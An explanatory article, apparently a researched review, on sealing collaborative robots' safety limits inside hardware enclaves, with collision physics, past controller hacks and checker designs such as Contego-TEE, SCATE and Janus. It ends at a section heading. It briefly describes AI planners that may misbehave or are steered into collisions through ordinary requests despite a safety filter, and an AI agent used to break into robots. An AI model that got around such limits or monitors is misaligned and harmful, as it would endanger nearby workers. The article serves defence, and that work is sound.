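# Sealing Robot Force, Speed and Range Limits in Hardware Enclaves

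## Where a robot's limits are stored and how software can change them

Engineers limit how hard a robot that works near people can push, how fast it can move and how far it can reach. Together, these safety limits make up the robot's safety envelope. A steel cage provides much of the protection around a traditional factory arm by keeping people out of reach while the arm moves. Collaborative robots share their workspace with people. DGUV, the association of German accident insurers, explains in its guidance on these machines that limits on force and range of motion can make a fence unnecessary.

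A robot's force, speed and range limits are usually numbers stored in a computer, so anyone who controls the software may be able to change them. A person standing beside the robot would see no difference until it moved.

One proposal is to keep the limits, and the code that enforces them, in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a part of a processor whose code and data the main operating system cannot read or change. The rest of the robot's software, including any AI model that plans its movements, could still request a fast movement but could not raise the speed limit. A second design with the same aim puts the limits in a separate safety controller, a computer built to functional-safety standards that monitors the robot and can stop it. A third puts a gateway between an AI planner and the robot that passes on only commands that satisfy a set of signed rules. Choosing between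 these designs requires knowing where the limits are stored today and who might want to change them.

### From a request to a motor

When someone asks a robot arm to put a cup on a shelf, the planner, the program that decides what the robot should do, breaks the request into movements. In newer robots, the planner is often an AI model. A high-level controller then works out where each joint has to be at every instant. *Janus*, a design by Longari, Jannone and colleagues for detecting attacks on industrial arms, describes this controller as usually a PC-type computer that issues its targets without measuring whether the arm has met them. The motor controller, a smaller processor further down, reads the joint sensors many times a second, compares the readings with the targets and adjusts the torque (turning force) of each motor. Drive electronics turn the motor controller's output into current.

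A limit can sit at any of these stages, and one robot may have several. The planner is a poor place for one, because an inoffensive instruction can still produce a dangerous swing of the arm. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI-driven robots, points out that the safety training of language models works on text, and that checking text does not establish whether a movement respects the limits of the joints or the surroundings.

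Some robots have a safety filter, a program between the planner's output and the motors that changes a command only when the command would break a safety rule (Bao, Li and colleagues, *Not an Accident*, 2026). Limits can also be part of the control loop, at a lower level than the filter. The arm in *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) compares the position, speed and torque of every joint with the researchers' stored boundaries 1,000 times a second. Each boundary includes a buffer, so the arm softens its movement before it reaches the manufacturer's own threshold, where a separate safety monitor would lock the brakes.

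*An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani et al., 2017) examines the controller of an older industrial arm made by ABB. The controller's main computer planned the path and passed targets to an "axis computer", which drove the motors. A separate safety board, made mostly of simple circuits and relays, blocked the robot in a dangerous condition, and users could not program it. The speed limits were among the control parameters, which the controller read from a file or set while running. A relay board of this kind can cut the motors' power when someone hits the emergency stop, but it does not protect a speed limit that another computer stores as an editable value.

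### Changing the limits on one current robot

Legitimate users need to change these values, so manufacturers let them. Standard Bots' *Safety*, a chapter of the manual for the company's Core robot arm, describes a typical arrangement. The safety page in the robot's settings is locked by default, and the user unlocks it with the robot's PIN. The user can then choose a factory preset, or turn presets off and enter custom limits for the speed and acceleration of the tool tip and the joints. The changes take effect only when the user taps "Apply Settings".

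The default preset limits the tool tip to 0.75 metres per second. Standard Bots considers this safe for most collaborative work but tells customers to do a full safety assessment before production, because the safe speed depends on payload, tooling and other factors. Several limits can apply at once: the global setting, a slow mode that an external sensor can trigger, a percentage slider and a limit for a single step of a program. Core always applies the lowest of them. A mistake in one step of a program can therefore slow the arm down but cannot push it past the global limit, so the global limit is the one worth protecting from attackers.

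On this arm, Core detects a collision by comparing the torque in each joint with the expected torque, and by reading an accelerometer inside each joint. The user can adjust the thresholds for both. Someone could therefore make the arm more dangerous without changing any speed limit, by reducing its sensitivity to collisions.

The emergency stop circuits meet Performance Level e, the highest grade of reliability in the machinery standards, and Standard Bots gives a worst-case response time of 600 milliseconds. The grade also covers the wired inputs and outputs. It measures how well a circuit copes with faults such as a broken wire or a stray signal, not how well it resists someone who changes a setting on purpose.

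### What happens when a speed limit doubles

The physics of a collision shows why one stored number matters so much. The usual starting point is ISO/TS 15066, the International Organization for Standardization's 2016 technical specification on collaborative robots. It limits the force and pressure that a robot may exert on each part of the body and gives a simple model for converting those limits into a speed. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct the derivation step by step.

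The model treats the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v, and the body part as a mass m_H at rest. Between them sits a spring of stiffness k, which represents the tissue. The spring presses hardest at the moment of greatest compression, when both masses are moving at the same speed. Conservation of momentum fixes that common speed:

v* = m_R v / (m_R + m_H)

The kinetic energy that the two masses have lost by then is ½μv², where μ is the "reduced mass":

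μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

All of this energy has gone into the spring, and a spring under a force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives

F = v√(μk)

Force rises in direct proportion to speed, but only with the square root of the reduced mass and of the tissue's stiffness. Quadrupling either one doubles the force at the same speed.

The tables in ISO/TS 15066 give the chest a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kg. The force limit is 140 newtons for sustained pressing and 280 newtons for a brief impact. Under the specification, a robot's effective mass is its payload plus half the mass of its moving parts. An arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load therefore has an effective mass of 10 kg, and the reduced mass μ is 10 × 40 / 50 = 8 kg. With the stiffness k at 25,000 newtons per metre, √(μk) is about 447, so each metre per second of speed adds about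 447 newtons of force. The arm reaches the 280-newton limit at about 0.63 metres per second.

If somebody doubles the stored limit to 1.25 metres per second and the arm moves at that speed, the same blow delivers 560 newtons, roughly the weight of a 57 kg person. The energy going into the chest rises fourfold, from about 1.6 to 6.3 joules. The motors, the program and the load have not changed. An emergency stop would not help, because in this model the force peaks about 28 milliseconds after contact.

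The same arithmetic explains why Standard Bots asks for an assessment of each installation. At 0.75 metres per second, an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg would hit a chest with about 335 newtons, which is over the limit, while an arm with an effective mass of about 6 kg would stay just under it.

These limits mark the onset of pain, so a force of 560 newtons clearly breaches the specification but does not necessarily mean broken ribs. The pain thresholds come largely from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. A summary of later research from DGUV (2019) describes most limits in the first edition as provisional, because the committee had no complete set of verified values when it published. The specification generally doubles the limits for brief impacts, not only the limit for the chest. Svarny, Rozlivek and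 colleagues (2020), who measured the impact forces of two commercial arms, quote the same pair of figures, 140 and 280 newtons, for the back of the hand.

Zanella and colleagues report that the method has since moved unchanged into a full standard, as Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, the revised standard for integrating industrial robots. The revision also treats only an application as collaborative, meaning a particular robot with a particular tool doing a particular job, and no longer the robot itself. The right speed depends on the load, the tool and the part of the body at risk, so a manufacturer cannot lock in one limit at the factory, and someone on site has to be able to set it.

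### Attacks that reached the limits

In 2017 two groups of researchers showed that attackers could gain the ability to set a robot's limits. One group studied arms made by Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer. Installers set maximum forces and speeds for these arms, as well as virtual planes that the arm must not cross, and protect the settings with a password. *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* describes how a researcher at the security company IOActive combined six flaws to take over the arm's computer through the network and replace the file that held the safety settings. Ordinary commands to the network service involved could not change those settings, but an attacker who controlled the operating system could change them without the password.

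Many installers also wrote down the file's checksum, a short number computed from its contents, so that they would notice any change. A checksum catches accidental errors, but computing one requires no secret, so the researcher was able to make the altered file produce the expected number. The demonstration ran the arm's real control program in the manufacturer's simulator, so it is strong evidence that the program would accept false limits but weaker evidence of how a physical arm's electronics would respond.

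Quarta and colleagues worked on a real ABB arm. They found flaws that let a remote attacker take complete control of the controller's computers and access the parameters that govern movement. They could also exploit the operator's trust in what the screen showed. On some collaborative robots, the switch between manual and automatic mode was a software panel, so an attacker could switch the robot to automatic while a person nearby believed it was in manual. ABB fixed most of the flaws after the researchers reported them.

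The official advice at the time concentrated on keeping attackers out. An advisory from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, credits members of both groups with finding flaws in the Universal Robots controller. It repeats the manufacturer's recommendations to let only trusted people near the control box, connect the robot to a network only where the work requires it, and put it behind a firewall. These measures are sensible, but they leave the limits just as exposed to anyone who gets in.

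More recent work suggests that robots have become easier to break into. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, used a human-guided AI hacking agent on three consumer robots. It helped find 38 flaws in about seven hours, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts. Nine of the flaws were in a robotic lawnmower made by Hookii. An open maintenance service gave full control of the mower's operating system without a password, and login details shared across the fleet made it possible to send commands to 267 mowers. The mower stored its property boundary and mowing zones in ordinary files, which the same access exposed. That boundary (a "geofence") limits the mower's working range.

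*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports that an attack on this mower overrode its safety functions and geofence. It cites the earlier paper for this, but that paper describes the access and the files and no override. Mayoral-Vilches also attributes all 38 flaws to the mower, when 38 was the total for the three robots. An attacker with full control of the operating system could very plausibly redraw the boundary, but a detailed public account of someone doing so would be better evidence.

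*Certifying Ghosts* also covers the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. The AI agent used a flaw in the robot's Bluetooth set-up, along with encryption keys that were identical on every unit, to gain full control of the operating system and operate the robot remotely. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, lists the same Bluetooth flaw for the G1 and three other Unitree models. Mayoral-Vilches does not report that anyone raised a particular force or speed limit.

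He and several of his co-authors on the earlier paper work for Alias Robotics, which sells a security product called the Robot Immune System. *Certifying Ghosts* presents that product as the remedy. With it installed, the agent achieved 14% of its attack goals on the humanoid, compared with 79% without it, and 8% on the mower, compared with 75%. Those figures come from the company's own tests and need independent confirmation. The underlying weakness needs less confirmation, because the 2017 groups found much the same on other robots, where an attacker who controlled the main computer could change the settings on it.

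### What an enclave changes

An enclave is meant to break that link. Robot researchers most often use TrustZone, a feature of processors designed by Arm that divides the processor into a secure world and a normal world. The operating system and almost all other software run in the normal world, and a small amount of critical code runs in the secure world. Longari and colleagues explain that the hardware assigns every memory address to one world or the other. If a speed limit is stored at a secure address, software in the normal world cannot overwrite it, even with full administrator rights.

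A processor reaches its sensors and motor interfaces through memory addresses, so a designer can use the same mechanism to assign these devices to the secure world. Interrupts, the signals that make a processor switch tasks, are also assigned to one world or the other, and the secure world can ignore those from the normal world while it runs. Assigning devices to the secure world matters at least as much as protecting the stored limit, because an attacker who can command the motors from the normal world can drive them past the limit without changing it.

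Isolation protects code only once it is running, so secure boot is used to check that the right code starts. When the robot powers up, each piece of software checks the signature on the next before starting it, beginning with code fixed in the chip. Attestation lets a fleet operator or inspector check which code is running in the enclave. The hardware produces a signed statement identifying that code, which they can compare with the approved version. Sealing, in the strict sense, means encrypting data under a key that only a given enclave on a given chip can obtain, although people also use the word loosely for putting a limit where ordinary software can't change it.

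All of this depends on the trusted code, meaning all the software that has to be correct for the protection to hold. Abela, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing*, warn against moving more and more software into the enclave, because a large enclave gives attackers as many openings as the system it was meant to be isolated from. A full motion planner with collision avoidance is much harder to trust than a speed check, which takes only a few lines of code.

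### Five adversaries

Whether an enclave helps depends on who is trying to change the limit. Researchers usually sort attackers by access. Quarta and colleagues separate those who come through the network from those who can touch the machine, while Abela and colleagues classify attackers by the privileges they have gained on the main computer. For a safety limit, it also matters what a person is authorized to do, because some people with a motive to change the limit are allowed to change other things on the robot.

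A remote software attacker, whether a person or an AI agent, has full control of the main operating system but cannot touch the hardware. The attacks on the Universal Robots arm, the ABB controller and the mower all fit this description, and enclaves were designed to defend against this kind of attacker.

The AI planner is an adversary inside the robot, and it may have been compromised or may behave badly on its own. It starts with fewer powers than the remote attacker, often only the ability to issue movement commands, but that may be enough. Bao and colleagues caused collisions on a G1 using only ordinary task requests, despite its safety filter. A planner that also has administrator rights on the robot's computer can do everything a remote software attacker can.

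An owner who wants more speed usually means no harm, and already has the PIN and the right to be in the room. Svarny and colleagues note that safety requirements limit a collaborative robot's speed, so each task takes longer and costs more. In the 2017 survey by Quarta and colleagues, about 30% of respondents found the default safety measures too limiting for some uses, and 60% had needed to customise them. Only 20 people answered, so the percentages are rough, but the motive is plausible.

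An insider with signing keys works for the manufacturer, or for a company that installs or maintains its robots, and can approve new limits or new code. If the insider signs a dangerous limit, the enclave accepts it as designed, because the signature is valid. If a whole fleet relies on the same key, much as the mowers relied on the same login details, the damage can spread well beyond one machine.

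A physical attacker can open the robot and work on its chips or wiring. Some attacks need little skill. For example, *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) describes an unprotected debugging connection on Unitree's four-legged Go2 robot through which a person could copy and replace the firmware, the robot's built-in software. The most skilled attackers are laboratories that disturb a chip's voltage or clock until it skips an instruction. An owner who finds the settings page too restrictive may also become a physical attacker, with the robot at hand and as much time as the job requires.

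## The case for an enclave on the robot's own processor

Researchers who put safety checks in an enclave are mostly concerned with remote software attackers. Feng and colleagues write that the functions that stop a robot safely should still work after an attacker has taken over the main controller, and few engineers would dispute this. A speed check that runs under Linux fails this requirement because anyone who controls Linux can switch it off. If the check runs in the processor's secure world instead, it keeps working after Linux is compromised.

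Using the robot's own processor also saves money, because many robots already contain a chip with TrustZone. Arm introduced the feature on the larger processors that run systems such as Linux, and later added it to its Cortex-M microcontrollers, small chips that can run a motor's control loop. Longari and colleagues designed Janus, published in 2024, for a Cortex-M chip. It needs no extra components or changes to the control code. A manufacturer that chooses a second computer instead has to buy it, find room for it and wire it to the sensors and the motor power.

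### Small code guarding large code

The enclave's supporters also argue that the trusted code can be small enough for people to examine properly. Engineers used simple software to guard complicated software before they applied the idea to enclaves. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a well-known version, the Simplex architecture, which has two controllers and a decision module. The complex controller performs better than the safety controller but may be too complicated to verify, whereas engineers can test the safety controller exhaustively. Both compute motor commands from the sensor data. The decision module normally passes on the complex controller's command, and switches to the safety controller when the machine violates its safety envelope.

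Simplex tolerates faults in the complex controller, but it does not by itself stop an attacker who controls the operating system from rewriting the decision module. An enclave prevents this by putting the module where the operating system cannot access it.

A basic limit checker is small. For an arm with six joints, checking upper and lower bounds on each joint's position, speed and torque takes 36 comparisons. A program that small can realistically be proved correct mathematically. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a safety monitor for robots that work with people, written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about the code. The proofs cover the same functions that run on live data, so there is no separate specification that could stop matching the program.

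Rashid's monitor takes its thresholds from a separate configuration, so the same code can work on different robots. A proof can therefore show that such a monitor reacts when a robot exceeds its configured speed, but not that this speed is safe for a particular tool near a particular part of the body. A compiled Lean program also includes supporting code, which would become part of the trusted code if the monitor ran in an enclave.

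The same caution applies to every enclave, because the comparisons are never the only trusted code. The program that starts the chip, the code that switches between the two worlds, the drivers that read the sensors and any operating system inside the enclave must also be correct. Longari and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, the flaws in TrustZone products lay in this surrounding software and not in TrustZone itself. That is a good reason to use less of this software. *TRUST.IO* (Spensky, Machiry and colleagues, 2020), a system that protects the motors and sensors of connected devices, runs no operating system kernel in the secure world.

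### Why the motor controller stays outside

The enclave protects the checker but not the program that drives the motors, mainly because engineers keep changing that program to tune it, fix it and add features. Longari and colleagues keep all of the control code in the normal world so that they can update it easily. If it ran inside the enclave, someone would have to examine and sign the trusted code again after every change, and a flaw in any version could give an attacker access to the limits.

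A checker is less likely to need changes. Longari and colleagues designed theirs to need no reconfiguration when the robot gets a new task.

An attacker who takes over the controller can still do anything the checker allows, such as stopping the arm or moving each weld by a millimetre so that the product fails later. Spensky and colleagues accept that their system cannot prevent an attacker from disabling a device. Other researchers have moved more of the robot's software inside the enclave, and in *Ringmaster* (2026) a drone's planner kept working in TrustZone after Linux had crashed. When the aim is to limit force or speed, though, a robot that stops working is a much smaller problem than one that moves too fast.

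### Comparing each command with fixed rules

The most direct kind of checker compares every motor command with rules that the designers wrote in advance. Hasan and Sibin Mohan built one called Contego-TEE, described in *Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (Hasan, 2019). They assume the attacker may have full administrator rights but has no physical access.

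In Contego-TEE, the control program runs under Linux and sends its commands to the motors over I2C, a simple connection between a processor and nearby chips. A modified Linux driver intercepts each command and passes it to the secure world. There the checker looks in a table of which programs may command which motors. It then reads the sensors to check whether the rules allow the command in that situation, and counts how many commands the program has already sent in the current period.

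The checker can respond to a failed command in two ways. Under the "ignore" policy, it drops the command and the motor continues with the last one it accepted. That can be dangerous for a machine that needs constant correction, such as a drone, so the checker can instead use a "fail-safe" policy and send a safe command of its own.

Hasan and Mohan tested the design on a small commercial rover that follows a line on the floor. They translated the manufacturer's control code by hand into three rules. If the line sensor reads below −2,500, the only permitted command is to turn right at a set speed. Above 2,500, the rover must turn left at the same speed, and between the two values it must go forward at a separately set speed.

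The researchers then planted malicious code in the rover's software. In one experiment the code switched off a motor, and the unprotected rover stopped making progress. With the checker on, the secure world sent the correct commands and the rover continued along the line. In the other experiment the code sent a burst of requests to go faster. The unprotected rover sped up, while the protected one kept a steady speed because the checker ignored all but one request in each 200-millisecond period.

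These tests used a physical robot, so they are better evidence than a simulation. But an attacker could satisfy the rule that stopped the burst by asking for one small increase in every period, and the rover could still end up going too fast. The design also needs an absolute limit on speed.

Over 10,000 trials, Hasan found that Contego-TEE's checks added about 20 milliseconds on average to the control program's running time, and 43.47 milliseconds in the worst case. He concludes that this version suits controllers that run 15 times a second or slower. That is fast enough for a slow rover, but an arm that checks its joints 1,000 times a second would go through 43 cycles during the worst-case delay.

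### Checking only some of the commands

The delay grows with the number of commands. A rover of the same kind sends four commands in each 200-millisecond cycle, two for wheel speed and two for wheel direction. Switching into the secure world took around 66 milliseconds on the researchers' board, and with all four checks the control program needed 261 milliseconds and missed its deadline. A rover that gets its steering commands late can leave its path or crash.

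Hasan and Mohan (2023), in *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted*, respond by checking only some of the commands. Their system, SCATE, calculates how many checks fit into a cycle without making any program late. It draws a new random selection each time, because an attacker would falsify any commands it always skipped.

Hasan and Mohan use game theory to set the odds. One player is the designer, who chooses how often to check each possible group of commands. The other is an attacker who knows those odds and chooses which commands to falsify. The designer gives every command a weight according to its importance. When the checked group and the falsified group partly overlap, the designer's reward is

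reward = weight of the checked commands / weight of all commands in either group

and the designer's cost is the same fraction with the weight of the falsified commands on top. An exact match between the groups earns a very high reward, and no overlap at all brings a very high cost. An optimisation program then finds the odds that earn the designer the most against an attacker who picks the most damaging reply.

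For example, a rover might have three commands in each cycle but time to check only two. If SCATE picks commands 1 and 2 a quarter of the time, 2 and 3 a quarter of the time, and 1 and 3 half of the time, it checks commands 1 and 3 in 75% of cycles each and command 2 in 50%. SCATE eventually checks every command, and the attacker cannot know when.

The researchers tested SCATE on the control programs of several machines, each with a planted attack. On the quadcopter, the attack corrupted the control settings and sent a wrong signal to the front right motor, and the checker compared each signal with a permitted range. On the pick-and-place robot arm, the attack sent a false angle to one joint so that the arm could not return to its starting position. The checker allowed no joint to turn more than 45 degrees. The table gives Hasan and Mohan's results, with delays converted from cycles to seconds.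 These delays are on top of those of a system that checks every command.

| Machine | Commands checked per cycle | Length of cycle | Average added delay in detection | Added delay, 99th percentile | Processor load saved compared with checking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 2 of 4 | 200 ms | 0.2 s | 0.6 s | 38% |
| Quadcopter | 2 of 5 | 200 ms | 0.4 s | 1.6 s | 47% |
| Robot arm | 2 of 4 | 250 ms | 0.75 s | 3 s | 30% |

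The quadcopter's figures are about what chance would produce. If SCATE picks two commands out of five at random, it misses a given command with probability 0.6, and misses it eight times in a row with probability 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%. The arm did worse than it would have with an even choice. With two commands picked out of four, a run of seven misses should be rarer than 1 in 100, yet the 99th percentile was 12 cycles. Perhaps the odds from the game led SCATE to check that command less often than the others.

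Hasan and Mohan argue that many machines can tolerate such delays because of their inertia. They simulated a 30-second drone flight in which false commands turned off the propellers at three moments. Each time, the drone lost some height before SCATE detected the attack, but it did not crash. The argument holds for a drone only if it is flying high enough, because a hovering drone falls about 12.6 metres if its propellers stop for 1.6 seconds.

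Inertia does not protect a person standing next to an arm in the same way. A blow to the chest can reach its peak force in 28 milliseconds, and the average delay for the robot arm in the table is more than 25 times as long. Hasan and Mohan acknowledge that false commands can get through when SCATE does not check them. A limit that applies to half of the commands is a useful deterrent against sabotage of a production line, but the robot can still exceed it.

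Making each check faster would be better than making fewer checks. Hasan and Mohan suggest collecting several commands and switching to the secure world once for all of them, which would remove most of the overhead on their rover. The choice of chip and software matters even more. On a software model of an Arm microcontroller with a simpler operating system, they measured a switching delay of 2 milliseconds instead of 66. Longari and colleagues measured 0.012 milliseconds for switching into the secure world and back on a real microcontroller board. A designer could probably use a chip of that kind, close to the motors, to compare every command with a speed limit without too much delay.

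### Ways around the checker

A checker is useful only if every command has to pass through it. Contego-TEE intercepts commands inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An attacker with administrator rights can often modify the kernel, and could then send commands to the motors without calling the checker. Hasan and Mohan themselves assume the attacker has those rights. SCATE can be bypassed too, because the commands it skips go directly from the normal world to the motors.

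TRUST.IO shows how to close that path. Spensky and colleagues assign the protected devices to the secure world. The hardware then blocks any write to them from the normal world, even one from a modified kernel, and hands control to the trusted code. The trusted code identifies the attempted operation and sends a cryptographic challenge to a trusted device elsewhere, such as the owner's phone. It carries out the write only if it receives the correct answer.

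That test establishes who sent a command but would not stop an authorised person from requesting a dangerous speed. A robot designer could keep the hardware trap and, instead of issuing the challenge, compare each command with the stored limit.

An enclave's security depends on the board as well as the design. Hasan and Mohan ran both of their systems on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, using OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for the processor's secure world. OP-TEE's documentation page *Raspberry Pi 3* warns that this combination "IS NOT SECURE". The processor can switch between the secure world and a normal one, but the board lacks the hardware to protect memory, connected devices and the start-up process. Trusted Firmware-A's *Raspberry Pi 3*, a guide to the software that starts the board, adds that both worlds can access all of the memory in use.

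The rover experiments therefore show that fixed rules can catch false commands, and roughly how long the checks take. They do not test whether an attacker in Linux could alter the checker, which is probably possible on this board. They also weaken the claim that an enclave costs nothing extra, because a manufacturer whose processor has TrustZone may still need a different board to get real isolation.

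### Comparing the motion with the physics

Checking commands against rules cannot show what the robot does after it receives them. Another kind of checker predicts how the robot should move and raises an alarm when the sensor readings don't match.

With six co-authors, Longari (2024), in *CyFence*, proposed a check of this kind for closed-loop controllers, which measure the result of each command and correct the next one. Give such a system a new target, or setpoint, and it often behaves like a weight on a damped spring. It overshoots, swings back and settles, with each swing smaller than the last. Two numbers describe this behaviour: the natural frequency ω_n, which is how fast the system would swing without damping, and the damping ratio ξ. The swings shrink in proportion to e^(−ω_n ξ t), so CyFence uses the limits

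bounds(t) = setpoint ± e^(−ω_n ξ t)

where t is the time since the setpoint changed, and the change has a size of one unit. Take a system with ω_n = 10 radians per second and ξ = 0.5. At the start the measurement may be one unit away from the setpoint. After 0.2 seconds it may be 0.37 units away, and after 0.6 seconds only 0.05. A measurement outside the band means that the machine is not settling as its design predicts.

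In the exact solution for a damped spring, the swings are larger by a factor of 1/√(1 − ξ²), about 15% in this example. A practical checker needs at least that much margin to avoid false alarms.

Such a check works only if an attacker cannot control any of its three steps: reading the sensor, comparing the reading with the band, and overriding the controller when the reading leaves the band. An attacker who controlled the first step could feed in false readings, one who controlled the second could widen the band, and one who controlled the third could block the override.

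CyFence was tested on a car's braking controller. The car stopped in 62.87 metres normally and in 90.68 metres under attack. With the monitor running, the attacked car stopped in 63.87 metres, one metre more than normal. Brakes are an easier case than a robot arm, because a braking controller has one task and a fairly predictable response. An arm carries different loads along different paths, and every joint affects the others.

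### The momentum residual in Janus

Janus deals with an arm by using its equations of motion. Longari and colleagues adapted a method that robot engineers already used to detect collisions and failing motors. The equations for an arm with several joints are

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) = τ + τ_K

q is the joint angles, q̇ their speeds and q̈ their accelerations. M is the arm's inertia (which changes with its posture), C covers the forces that arise when joints turn together, and g is the pull of gravity. On the right, τ is the torque that should be acting on the joints and τ_K is any extra torque from an attack.

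One could solve this equation for τ_K directly, but that would require the accelerations, which are hard to measure cleanly. The method avoids them by using the arm's momentum, p = M(q)q̇. The rate of change of the momentum is M(q)q̈ plus a term for the changing inertia. For a robot arm, the rate of change of M equals C + Cᵀ, where Cᵀ is the transpose of C, and substituting this into the equation of motion gives

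ṗ = τ + τ_K + Cᵀq̇ − g

Everything in this equation except τ_K follows from the angles, the speeds and the expected torque. The checker can therefore add up the expected changes in momentum and compare the total with the actual momentum. The difference, multiplied by an adjustable gain K_I, is the residual r:

r(t) = K_I [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (τ + Cᵀq̇ − g + r) ds ]

Differentiating this and inserting the expression for ṗ leaves a very simple result:

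ṙ = K_I (τ_K − r)

The residual stays near zero in normal operation and settles at the value of any extra torque. If the attack applies a constant torque τ_K from time zero, then r(t) = τ_K(1 − e^(−K_I t)). With a gain K_I of 50 per second, for example, the residual reaches 63% of τ_K after 20 milliseconds.

Whether the check can expose an attacker depends on where the checker gets τ. Longari and colleagues describe the residual as the gap between the torque the motors absorb and the torque they should need to follow the planned path. However, their formula takes τ from the motor controller, which is the program under suspicion, and their security design has the secure world calculate torque from current and position sensors. Measured torque alone would not expose an attacker, because it always matches the arm's real movement, apart from friction and outside pushes, no matter who is commanding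 the arm. To reveal false commands, the trusted code has to use the torque that the planned path requires.

### How Janus runs on the chip

When the robot powers up, the chip starts in the secure world. The trusted code divides memory and devices between the two worlds and gives itself sole access to the sensors the check depends on. It copies their readings to the normal world if the motor controller needs them. Then it sets a timer and switches to the normal world, where the motor controller runs as usual.

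When the timer runs out, the hardware suspends the motor controller and switches back to the trusted code. The controller cannot block or delay this, because the timer belongs to the secure world. The trusted code reads the sensors, calculates the residual and compares it with a threshold. If the residual is below the threshold, the code resets the timer and returns control. Otherwise it stops the motors and halts, and the robot stays stopped until someone restarts it.

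Longari and colleagues ran this cycle on a real microcontroller board, where it took 1.408 milliseconds. Switching between worlds took less than 1% of that time, and calculating the residual took the rest. The board had no arm attached. They tested the detection itself in a simulation of a two-joint arm, which followed a straight line, a triangle, a square and an S-shape for ten seconds each.

Janus caught abrupt attacks quickly in the simulation. When the attack made the controller misread the joint positions by a fixed amount, detection took between 0.01 and 0.07 seconds, and the arm strayed by at most 2.26 millimetres. When the attack held the motor torque at a constant 30 newton-metres, detection took between 0.15 and 0.39 seconds, and the arm strayed by between 7 and 52 millimetres. Some of these times are long compared with a collision, so the arm might hit a person close to it before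 Janus raises the alarm.

Gradual attacks were harder to catch. In one, a steadily growing error in the position reading made the arm drift off its path. Such a drift produces only a small, constant residual. On the straight line, none of the three tested versions of the check raised an alarm, and the arm ended up 280.8 millimetres off course. On the square, all three detected the same attack, though one took 2.58 seconds.

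The choice of threshold contributes to this weakness. Longari and colleagues set it by trial so that friction and model errors would not trigger an alarm on any of the test paths, which guaranteed that their results would show no false alarms. They also let the threshold rise during each movement. In the simplest version of the check, it was about 50 times as high after ten seconds as at the start, so an attacker who waits until late in a movement can cause a much larger deviation without triggering an alarm.

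Some measurements came from a real arm with six motors. During normal work, its residual was around a thousand times smaller than the thresholds from the simulation, which suggests that false alarms would be rare and that a tighter threshold might be possible. But the simulated arm was a different machine, with two links of 50 kg each, and nobody attacked the real one. It is still unknown whether Janus would detect an attack on a working industrial arm.

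Longari and colleagues consider slow drift a limited danger to people and a greater one to products. That may understate the danger to people when the limit is on working range. The drift adds little speed, but it can take an arm 28 centimetres into a space where someone is standing, with the arm moving at its normal speed.

### Fixed rules on a complicated robot

Longari and colleagues criticise Contego-TEE because someone has to write its rules in advance. They accept that this is feasible for a simple machine with one task, but argue that the rules soon become complicated and inflexible on anything larger. The rover supports their point, because its three rules prescribe the correct command for every reading of the line sensor and so effectively duplicate the controller. An arm that both packs boxes and sands table tops would need a separate set of rules for each job.

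A hard limit does not have this problem, because it does not depend on the task. The joint that may not turn past 45 degrees has the same limit during every job. SCATE's rover check simply accepted wheel speeds between 70 and 100 on the controller's scale and rejected the rest. A list of what the robot must never do can stay short, unlike rules for what it should do, which become unwieldy.

This reply works well for speed and range limits. Checking joint limits takes only comparisons. To check the speed of the tool tip, the checker must first calculate it from the joint angles and speeds, but the formula depends only on the arm's geometry and the tool's length. If the secure world reads the true joint angles, a simple position limit would also catch the slow drift that Janus missed, though only once the arm crossed that limit.

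Force is harder to limit than speed or range. The checker can easily cap each motor's torque, but motor torque is not the same as the force on a person's chest. The motors also use torque to hold the arm up and accelerate it, and an arm that is already moving can hit hard with very little torque. Measuring contact force requires a force sensor or a model of the arm, and the momentum residual is a standard way to estimate it. A sensible enclave might therefore use fixed bounds for speed and range and a residual to detect unexpected force. Its trusted code would be larger than 36 comparisons but still far smaller than a motion planner.

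### What the designers take on trust

Fixed rules protect a robot only as well as they are written. Hasan and Mohan assume for SCATE that the system's engineers supply a checker that recognises every attack. Where the rules depend on sensor readings, as on the rover, a false reading can make the checker accept a wrong command. Longari and colleagues likewise assume for Janus that the sensors and motors are trustworthy. Their threat model includes an insider who plugs an infected USB drive into the controller, but not one who opens the controller. None of these designs covers an attacker with physical access who disturbs the chip's voltage.

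The physics-based designs also assume that the commanded motion is trustworthy, which matters more for robots with AI planners. CyFence centres its band on the setpoint, so a false setpoint moves the band too. Janus takes the output of the high-level controller as its trusted reference, and Longari and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that change the robot's task. Suppose an AI planner orders the arm to swing at full speed through where a worker is standing. If the high-level controller passes the order on and the motor controller follows it accurately, the torque matches the planned path, the residual stays near zero and Janus raises no alarm.

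Longari and colleagues reply that other techniques, such as trusted computing, can protect the high-level controller, and that one can check its calculations by repeating them in a simulation. Those measures help against someone who tampers with the controller's software, but not when genuine software receives a dangerous order, because the simulation would reproduce the same dangerous path. A fixed speed limit in the secure world would slow that swing regardless of who ordered it or why.

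## The case for a separate safety controller or a mechanical limit

A machinery safety engineer would probably welcome a fixed speed limit but object to running it on the same processor as the software it guards against. Machine builders dealt with failing controls long before robots ran AI models. In functional safety, their discipline for protective functions that depend on electronics or software, the usual solution is a safety controller with its own processor, sensors and means of stopping the motors.

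### How engineers grade a safety function

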